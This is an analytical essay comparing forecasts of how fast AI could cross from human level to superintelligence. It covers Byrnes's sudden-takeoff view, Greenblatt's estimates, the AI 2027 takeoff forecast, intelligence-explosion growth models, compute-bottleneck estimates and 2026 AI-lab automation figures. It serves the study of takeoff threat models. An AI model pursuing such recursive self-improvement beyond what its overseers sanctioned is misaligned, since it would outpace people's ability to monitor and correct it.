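### Greenblatt's probabilities

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a small team would build a system that goes from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger and better-funded group had created powerful AI. The team would have less computing power than 32 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres). The estimate assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of regulation. It reflects his own reasoning, and in a forecast he would go slightly higher out of deference to people who think the scenario is more likely.

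Greenblatt's 3% applies only to the most extreme version of the basement story, so it is not the chance that Byrnes is right. Byrnes allows up to two years for the takeoff. A team that took six months would fit his account but wouldn't count towards the 3%, and the same is true of a team that used 200 chips. Greenblatt gave no probability for a research gap of 30 person-years or less.

For sudden advances more broadly, he puts about 10% on a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress occurring before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% on one occurring at any time before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He equates two years of progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He warns that this equivalence may not hold if present methods have limits that no amount of computing can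 overcome. He also says that people in AI safety tend to underrate the chance of such jumps.

Greenblatt expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, depending on where one starts counting, and gives some probability to about a decade. Much of that overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. A six-month takeoff might also fail Christiano's test, because it leaves no room for a four-year doubling unless AI has sped up the economy well before takeoff starts. The main difference is that Greenblatt expects large companies with large clusters to go through takeoff using increasingly powerful AI, while Byrnes expects it to happen almost out of sight.

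Greenblatt bases this view on general expectations about technology, on the belief that people will first achieve things with a lot of computing power, and on the pace of LLM progress as a guide to what another method might do. The view doesn't depend on LLMs becoming superintelligent, which he regards as far from certain.

### Does the investment boom count as evidence?

Greenblatt also thinks that events so far are some evidence against the basement story. People who expected a gradual takeoff predicted massive investment in AI before AGI, and the investment came. The basement story implied almost nothing about investment, and Greenblatt remembers Yudkowsky predicting that AI would have little economic effect before AGI. Greenblatt treats this as roughly two-to-one evidence for the gradual view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would lower the probability of the basement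 story from 50% to 33%, while someone who had given it 90% would still give it about 82%.

Byrnes had answered the same argument in his 2023 exchange with Christiano. He said that the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody thinks less of the law for that. In the same way, his belief in a fast takeoff is about AGI and implies nothing about how much money other software will make. To predict that, he would look at what the software can do and how large its markets are. Language translation alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so he thought no sensible person could have expected revenue from AI short of AGI to stay below $1 billion forever.

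Christiano pressed Byrnes on where the growth would stop, arguing that if Byrnes thought such AI could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion, he should have a reason for the cutoff. Byrnes suggested that its impact would level off at an importance comparable to that of the internet, cars or the printing press. Christiano said his own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%.

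Byrnes's comparison with tritium is partly fair, since an investment boom in LLMs is weak evidence about an algorithm that nobody has found. But a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense also requires that LLMs stop short of transforming the world, and each improvement in LLMs makes that slightly less plausible. The boom is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden arrival in an unprepared world than against a small research gap.

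### When gradual improvement has a sudden effect

In the same exchange Byrnes gave a reason for expecting a cutoff, one of the better replies to the view that weaker versions come first. An intelligent system can form a new concept, learn it permanently and build on it. It can also notice that two of its beliefs conflict, fix the conflict and avoid repeating the mistake. He thought LLMs could do these things a little, but not well enough to repeat them indefinitely without going wrong. He argued that a system that did them reliably could keep improving and would "rocket" to superhuman ability, the way AlphaZero improved by playing against itself.

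A simple model shows how this could produce a jump. Suppose each sound new idea leads on average to k further sound ideas. If k is below 1, the process dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) ideas, counting the first. That makes 10 ideas when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99. Once k passes 1, the total grows without limit. A small improvement in the system can therefore turn a process that dies out into one that sustains itself, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Byrnes lists nuclear chain reactions among his possible examples of sudden breakthroughs, though he grants that physicists couldn't have produced one much earlier, because they lacked the physics.

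The model only partly supports him. A system with k = 0.99 is ten times as productive as one with k = 0.9, and people would surely notice it. How much warning they got would depend on how much research it took to raise k from 0.9 to 1, which the model doesn't specify. They would get almost no warning if one discovery raised k from 0.5 to 1.1, but a great deal if researchers raised it by a hundredth at a time.

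Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* described a more ordinary way for smooth progress to have abrupt effects. The commenter expected, as Greenblatt would, that memory and lasting learning would be poor at first and improve gradually, but thought usefulness would still jump because people have to check the AI's work. If a job takes a person ten hours and checking an AI's attempt takes three, the human time falls towards three hours as the AI improves, then stays there until the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked, when it drops to zero.

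This would make Christiano's test less useful as a warning, since economic output could lag behind the AI's ability and then jump. It wouldn't reduce the amount of research between human-level AI and superintelligence. Researchers who tested the AI directly would see its reliability rise throughout the improvement, even while the effect on the economy was small.

### How far it is across the human range

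The human range is the span of ability on a task from an ordinary or skilled person to the best person alive. If this range is narrow compared with the usual pace of progress, AI might pass from mediocre to superhuman before anyone could make much use of it, whereas a wide range would leave AI useful but imperfect for a long time. The commenter with the 20 innovations suspected that the range is wide, which would slow down every kind of AI, including kinds that don't imitate people.

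Byrnes's favourite comparison is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which he says took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become strongly superhuman. Greenblatt checked the claim against AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go. Go players' strength is measured in Elo points, and under the standard formula a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91%. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero rose from about 2,400 points, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best.

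Forty hours of training uses a little under three times as much computation as fifteen. Greenblatt estimated that the extra training improved play by 1.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's abilities spread around the average). He assumed that between 100,000 and a million people play Go seriously. These figures imply a gain of about four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation.

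Greenblatt thinks the true rate was lower. Comparing two points in one training run can make progress look too fast, partly because of the training schedule and partly because the network's size suits one point better than the other. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach both ratings. The original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, probably crossed the range even more slowly, though he calls that a guess from circumstantial evidence. He settled on two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase.

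Greenblatt measures the whole crossing from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to strongly superhuman play, three above the best human or 7.5 above the median. The distance is 5.5 standard deviations. If a tenfold increase in computation adds g standard deviations, the crossing takes 10^(5.5/g) times as much computation. Greenblatt estimates about 30 to 300 times. The exact ends of his range for g give 24 to 560, which is close enough for estimates of this kind.

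He doubts that general ability will take as little compute to improve as Go did. In 2025 he judged that LLMs were gaining about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, and he expected about 1.2 at the point where AI matches top humans. He discussed these rates further in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He could also imagine the rate rising to between four and six, since he believes that a human brain ten times larger, once it had adapted, might gain about four standard deviations in IQ. The table applies each rate to the same crossing. Its last column follows Greenblatt in equating two years with a 400-fold increase, or 20-fold a year.

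| Gain per tenfold increase | Basis | Increase needed for the crossing | Time at 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 standard deviations | The most Greenblatt readily imagines at AGI | 8 times | 8 months |
| 4 | Upper estimate from Go | 24 times | 13 months |
| 2 | Lower estimate from Go | 560 times | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | His expectation as AI matches top humans | 38,000 times | 3.5 years |
| 1 | His estimate for LLMs in 2025 | 320,000 times | 4.2 years |

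The crossing thus takes an increase of hundreds of times in Go, but tens of thousands of times for general ability if Greenblatt's expectation is right. Even the sudden 400-fold jump to which he gives a 10% chance would bring only about three standard deviations, at 1.2 per tenfold increase, which is a little over half the crossing. The crossing would take less time if AI sped up AI research along the way.

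None of these increases is measured in person-years of research, which limits how much they count against Byrnes. If he is right that one gaming GPU is enough to train an AI to human level, its developers could get 560 times as much computing power by renting chips, with almost no further research. Even 38,000 times as much would be within reach of a large company. But if the first human-level AI already fills the largest data centre in the world, nobody can buy 560 times as much, and most of the increase has to come from better algorithms. A wide human range therefore implies a large research gap only if human-level AI needs a lot of computing power to begin with, and Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about whether it does.

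AlphaGo Zero gives Byrnes some support too. Nobody improved the program between hours 15 and 40, so the research gap over that stretch was zero, as it would be in his case of a single training run that continues to ASI. The earlier AlphaGo also crossed part of the range quickly. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. If 20 people worked on it full time in between, the improvement took about eight person-years. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, while an AI learning to run a company has nothing like that to practise on.

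### Chess, mathematics and long tasks

Over longer periods, AI progress in games looks much less sudden. Programs that could play a full game of chess appeared in the late 1950s, but Deep Blue did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Go programs date from the late 1960s and took almost half a century to reach the same level. AI Impacts, a research group, has collected histories of how long AI took to cross the human range at various tasks, and the commenter thought they gave some support to the idea that this range is wide. Greenblatt adds that programs using imitation and human rules of thumb had already come fairly close to good human players.

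Byrnes accepts the history but draws a different lesson from it. He compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. LLMs are in many ways already within the human range, so progress through that range may be slow with LLMs and fast with whatever replaces them. Greenblatt pointed out that, if taken seriously, the comparison would imply that LLMs automate a substantial share of human work first, and that the new method then overtakes the best humans in a year or two using enormous computing resources. That scenario is very different from a brain in a basement. Byrnes had called his analogy imperfect, and Greenblatt agreed.

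The decades that chess programs took to go from weak to superhuman are also a poor measure of how much research was needed. For much of that time, programs improved because computers did, and few people worked on them by today's standards. Such slow progress shows that weak versions can exist for a long time, but not that making them superhuman takes thousands of person-years.

Recent results in mathematics show a much quicker crossing. When Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, released the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. The two scores come from different versions of the test, since Epoch corrected many faulty problems in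 June 2026 and cut the set from 50 to 43, but the improvement over those 14 months was still large.

This is good evidence that other fields need not take decades just because chess did. It is weaker evidence about the research gap, because large companies put a lot of money and people into LLMs during those months. Mathematics problems with definite answers also suit AI training unusually well, and a model can master them without being able to found a company.

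Measurements of longer tasks come closer to what Byrnes means by AGI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its test tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. METR's January figures showed the horizon doubling about every three months since 2024. Later estimates, including one by Anthropic in June 2026, put the doubling time at about four months.

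That is fast, but it is the pattern Christiano and Greenblatt would predict. Each model was somewhat better than the one before, and companies sold the weaker models while they built the stronger ones. The tasks are mostly in software, though, and someone still has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. Sixteen hours is also very short compared with the years it takes to build a company. Byrnes can accept all these measurements, because he never expected LLMs to improve suddenly. Given the measurements, gradual improvement is the natural guess for a method that learns as LLMs do, but they are weaker evidence about a method that learns differently.

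## The case that the gap is large but AI researchers cross it quickly

Most people who expect LLMs to become superintelligent think that a great deal of research remains and that AI will do most of it. The best-known version of this idea is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Byrnes contrasts with his own view. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explain its numbers in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which puts the median time from an AI that can do all the programming in AI research to ASI at about one year. The forecast assumes that this AI arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that no later training run uses more computing power, so further progress has to come from better software. If AI research on software alone makes progress accelerate, with a fixed stock of chips, this is called a software intelligence explosion.

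### From superhuman coder to ASI

Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a "superhuman coder", which matches a company's best programmer at the coding that AI research requires. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, and each copy finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as that programmer would. People still decide which experiments to run. A "superhuman AI researcher" also makes those decisions, and it matches the best human researcher at them, with the same advantage in speed and numbers. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is far better at AI research than any person. Measured in doublings of value, the gap between its work and the best human researcher's is twice the gap between the best researcher's work and that of the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over people in every kind of intellectual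 work.

For each step, they estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the step.

| Step | Years for people alone (median and 80% range) | Speed-up from AI | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
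| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The calendar times follow from the other columns. Suppose a step would take people H years, and the speed-up grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work proceeds. The step then takes

T = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

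For the 19-year step, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.30 years. The 95-year step takes 0.16 years. The four-year step takes 0.40 years, or about 0.3 after allowing for the chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. AI would do 118 years of human research in roughly ten months. The median for the whole takeoff is somewhat longer, with ASI in April 2028, because any of the steps might be very slow. The 80% range for ASI's arrival runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

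The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, people will have done about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. Another five years' worth brings AI level with the best researcher, increasing the total by half. They assume that every further jump as large as the one from median to best requires the total to grow by half again. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps away, so the total must rise from 15 years' worth of research to about 34, an increase of 19.

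This rule makes the forecast very sensitive to the assumption that the jump from median to best takes five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work through a case in which it takes ten. The total then doubles with each jump, and the next step takes 60 years instead of 19. The same rule puts the last step at about 560 years instead of about 80. If the speed-ups stay the same, the last two steps together would take nearly two years instead of less than six months. Five and ten years are both well within Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of one to 25 years.

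### Where the speed-ups come from

A superhuman coder might cut coding time a hundredfold, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to make research only about five times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people have to choose and interpret them. The gain comes mostly from using chips more efficiently, since the company could use all its chips for its best project, test ideas at a smaller scale and catch bugs before an experiment starts.

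They estimated the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. Multiplying the separate gains gave 417, which they thought was too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. In the calculation that gave 26, researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their work. That cuts their progress per hour to an estimated 22% (their formula gives 26%), so the company progresses about seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. A penalty for the copies' shared blind spots then reduces the result to 26.

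Several of these factors rest on tiny surveys, including a survey of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a disclaimer from December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The professional forecasters they consulted at FutureSearch predicted somewhat slower progress, with about half a year for the step to a superhuman researcher and one year for the step after that.

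Critics often object that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with much better judgement would choose more valuable experiments, so progress could speed up even if every experiment took as long as before. This is a good reply as long as an AI can tell in advance which experiments are worth running. Their survey suggests people already differ a lot in this skill. Respondents thought a company would progress about three times as fast if all its researchers had the best researcher's judgement rather than the median researcher's.

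The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has since replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier one did, largely because the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. Smaller early speed-ups need not lengthen takeoff much, however. If the superhuman coder made research three times as fast instead of five times, takeoff would be less than two months longer under the formula above.

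### Where the millions of person-years come from

Byrnes doesn't show how he reached his figure of millions of person-years for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland give no total, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. They expect the leading company to have the equivalent of 50,000 AI researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best humans. That workforce would do 1.5 million person-years of research per calendar year, or about 1.3 million in ten months, so Byrnes's "millions" is about right as a count of the work the AIs do.

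This figure overestimates the human work needed to close the same gap. The company has 50,000 AI researchers, about 30 times the number of its human researchers, which implies roughly 1,700 humans. Those humans would do about 200,000 person-years of research in 118 years. The AIs need more than six times as much labour to make the same progress because they duplicate one another's efforts and wait for experiments.

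Byrnes counts the work of human researchers, so 200,000 person-years is the fairer comparison for his 0 to 30. He also starts counting earlier, when a method first impresses people, but that would add only about ten years to the 118. If every step took people only the low end of its 80% range, the total would be about six years, or 10,000 person-years. That is still more than 300 times his upper figure, so the choice of unit explains very little of the disagreement.

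### A model of the feedback loop

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a speed-up for each milestone. Economists instead use a model in which the speed-up follows from the feedback between better AI and more research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) applies this model to current estimates. Chan and Winter wrote it with colleagues including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

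In the model, A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, measured in effective researchers. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ gives the returns to effort, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides the growth rate of software by 2^β.

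Once AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and dividing by A gives the growth rate

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

If r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If r equals 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

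Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, a doubling of A roughly halves the growth rate because ideas get harder to find, but the doubled workforce multiplies it by 2.64. The net effect is to multiply the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes about 0.76 of the time of the one before. All the doublings together take

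1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 4.2

times as long as the first. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on recent gains in training efficiency. The whole infinite series is then over in 19 months.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since the start | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 8 times |
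| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 months | 32 times |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 months | 512 times |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 months | 1 million times |
| 30th | 78 minutes | 19.0 months | 1 billion times |

After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. If the workforce stayed at its initial size, the 512-fold improvement would take about 300 years under the same equation.

The λ estimate of 1.40 may be too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the growth theory behind this equation takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues suggest that such estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips, since computing power grew rapidly over the same years. If λ were 1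 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below 1 and progress would not accelerate. However, the two exponents come from a joint estimate, so correcting λ would probably change β. In two of the three subfields, the 90% ranges for r also extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run and the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland use an r of about 4 for this reason. They argue that better algorithms make new things possible as well as reducing the compute needed for old ones, and that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. They say Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, had lowered his estimate from 2 to 1.2 by 2025. With r at 1.2 and the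 same β, all the doublings would take nearly three years in total instead of 19 months.

### Why no real process follows the curve

Nobody could retrain an AI in 78 minutes with anything like current methods, since large training runs can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity at 19 months as the point where the model breaks down. Researchers must solve some problems one after another, hardware runs at a limited speed, and r has to drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

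Ord focuses on how long each round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI to the better AI it helps to build. If that time can't shrink below some minimum, software never becomes infinitely good by a fixed date, however much each round improves it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, in the model used by Chan and colleagues, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it rules this out. Growth can still be extremely fast. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, their result implies that the total number of doublings would eventually grow almost fourfold every year.

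A more serious limitation for estimating the research gap is that the model doesn't specify how many doublings separate a human-level researcher from superintelligence. As Ord points out, A measures how efficiently the software runs, so the equations describe a "labour explosion" in which the same chips run more and more researchers of the same ability. Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more useful. His view is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the gap to judgement, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do.

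### How large an explosion might be

Kokotajlo and Lifland report that in a 2023 study, Davidson estimated a 65% chance that full automation of AI research would lead to a software explosion, with a median gain in effective compute of 100 to 1,000 times if it did. By 2025, he thought there was a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of ordinary AI progress into one, a gain of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times.

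By Greenblatt's figures from the previous section, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability, so a gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times would add between 3.6 and 4.8. On the same figures, the distance from a skilled person to strongly superhuman performance is 5.5 standard deviations, so an explosion of this size would fall a little short if it began at the level of a skilled person. But an AI that has fully automated AI research must already match very good researchers, so it would start further along.

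Modellers disagree enormously about how far software can improve. Epoch AI's GATE model limits software to 10,000 times its present efficiency by default, while the default limit in Davidson's model is a trillion times. A 10,000-fold limit would hardly shorten the explosion, since a gain of that size takes about 18 of the 19 months in the simple model above. But it could easily determine whether the explosion produces superintelligence. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch expect a gain of less than ten times, because they think r is near or below 1 after accounting for the data and computing power that experiments use. At Greenblatt's rate, that gain would add at most 1.2 standard deviations.

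Another Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025), argues for rapid progress without relying on r. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. Part of this growth comes from more chips, and it would continue for a while even if software improved no faster than it does now. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort will grow nearly as fast as AI's. MacAskill concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could take less than ten years. His conclusion is about technology in general and doesn't imply that AI gets from human level to ASI within a year. But it does mean that even if r is small, the workforce closing the research gap would be larger than the human one.

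The AI workforce might be larger than in *AI 2027*. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that LLMs process) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that AI at the level of expert researchers needs no more computing power to run than today's models. If labour were all that mattered, 20 million researchers would do 200,000 person-years of work in less than four days. Even the most optimistic forecasters expect this to take much longer, because they think AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for experiments and training runs.

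### What the AI companies measured in 2026

The model starts from full automation, which no company has reached. Chan and colleagues collect the companies' own reports of how close they are. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% figure needs an independent check.

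Neither percentage measures how much faster Anthropic's research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people spend time explaining tasks and checking results, or larger, because AI also does useful work that nobody would have had time for. A company whose AI writes most of its code may also be far from having what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best programmer at 30 times the speed.

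OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee. Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of research effort, because it counts running time whether or not the work is useful. OpenAI says that more computing power also contributed to the increase in activity and that human steering remains important. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

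Counting finished research is difficult too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. Li and colleagues cite this to show that producing a result and validating it are separate jobs. If AI produces results faster than anyone can check them, the number of results will grow faster than useful research effort.

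The most direct evidence on the strength of the feedback loop comes from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) by Tom Cunningham and others, which examines when AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Drawing on that analysis, Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains so far are too small to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. One would expect to see much the same in 2026 whether Kokotajlo and Lifland's account is right but their dates are wrong, or AI is going to level off as a very good assistant.

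Waiting for clear acceleration may also give little warning. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer, who sees each one as it happens, would need to tell an explosion from steady growth. If each improvement makes software 10% better, their formula gives about 29 at a 5% error rate. In the worked case above, software would by then be about 15 times better, and about 12 of the 19 months would have passed. Real observers see much less, so failing to measure acceleration is weak evidence that it hasn't begun.

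### High difficulty or low difficulty

In terms of Bostrom's formula, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect recalcitrance to be high and to keep rising, but they expect the speed-up from AI to more than make up for it. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to stay low. All three predict that the world will change within months, but for different reasons. If AI never learned to do research, the same company would need more than a century to cross the gap Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, while a small team would still need a year or two to cross the one Byrnes describes.

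The two accounts could also both be right. LLMs might do the research that discovers brain-like AGI, which would then need very little further work to reach ASI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies that he expects LLMs to help with the discovery only in the way other research tools do, such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He adds that he isn't sure it would matter to him if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

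Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher requires solving a scientific problem, for example how to learn from much less data than current methods need. They think people would solve it in about five years, judging by how many similar problems researchers solved in the past decade. If AI made research five times as fast, it would take one year. The same speed-up would shorten Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years for brain-like AGI to between one and five years.

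But a superhuman coder might not shorten it that much. Its fivefold speed-up comes from running experiments faster and wasting fewer chips, which helps most when researchers already know what to try. If Byrnes is right that they lack a basic idea about how brains learn, faster coding would help them test their guesses but wouldn't improve the guesses. Much would then depend on whether LLMs can supply new ideas as well as code.

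## The case that the crossing takes decades

People who expect slow progress reply that research needs more than the thought a clever algorithm or a large AI workforce would supply. Experiments require chips, and some knowledge comes only from trying things in the world. Their arguments concern both how long it takes to build ASI and how long ASI would then need to change the world. Either could take decades even if the other is quick.

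### When experiments limit research

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so they need computing power as well as ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute, K, and research labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort:

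F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the workforce grows. Effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, however many researchers there are. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the effort of a company that starts with one unit of each input.

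This changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. In the model from the previous section, progress accelerates if λ, the returns to effort, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that this condition applies only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of the returns, (1 − γ)λ, must exceed β. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

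The table shows the previous section's worked case with different values of σ. In every row, λ is 1.40, β is 1.01, the starting pace is the same, the stock of chips is fixed, and compute and labour have equal weights. In the original case, where effort grew in proportion to the AI workforce, software became 512 times better in about 17 months.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Most that labour alone can achieve | Time to make software 512 times better |
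|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 130 years |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | 29 years |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times | 18 years |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit | 12 years |
| 2 | 270 times | No limit | 4 years |

On these assumptions, the crossing can take decades without an extreme value of σ. The threshold at σ = 1 determines whether labour alone can raise effort without limit, but it matters less than the debate about it suggests, because σ values of 0.9 and 1 give fairly similar times for the first 512-fold improvement.

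### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic method measures how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and it gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as you would expect if one can easily be substituted for the other.

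Their second method counts experiments instead of raw computing power. The best models keep getting larger, so an experiment at nearly full scale costs more each year. The number a company can run is

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the share of spending that went on wages still fell. That pattern suggests that the companies could not replace experiments with people. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

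The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is little evidence that it is correct.

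The first estimate isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this one is on the other side of the threshold. They think the first method has better data, but they point out that if the method were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer. All the evidence also comes from companies with human researchers, and none of these companies had its research workforce grow a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same.

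### Ways around the limit

The best reply to the argument that computing power limits AI research is that AI researchers might get steadily better at extrapolating from small runs, which would give them more useful experiments with no new chips. The improvement has to continue, because a fixed ratio, such as always being able to learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, does not affect whether progress accelerates. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue similarly that better judgement makes each experiment more valuable. The reply is weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only at full scale.

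Companies can also raise the ceiling on effort by buying more chips. With σ below 1, the ceiling rises in proportion to research compute. But if the second method is right, buying chips helps only when companies don't use them to train proportionately larger models. Greenblatt, in his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, adds that manufacturing more chips can be much slower than taking over existing data centres.

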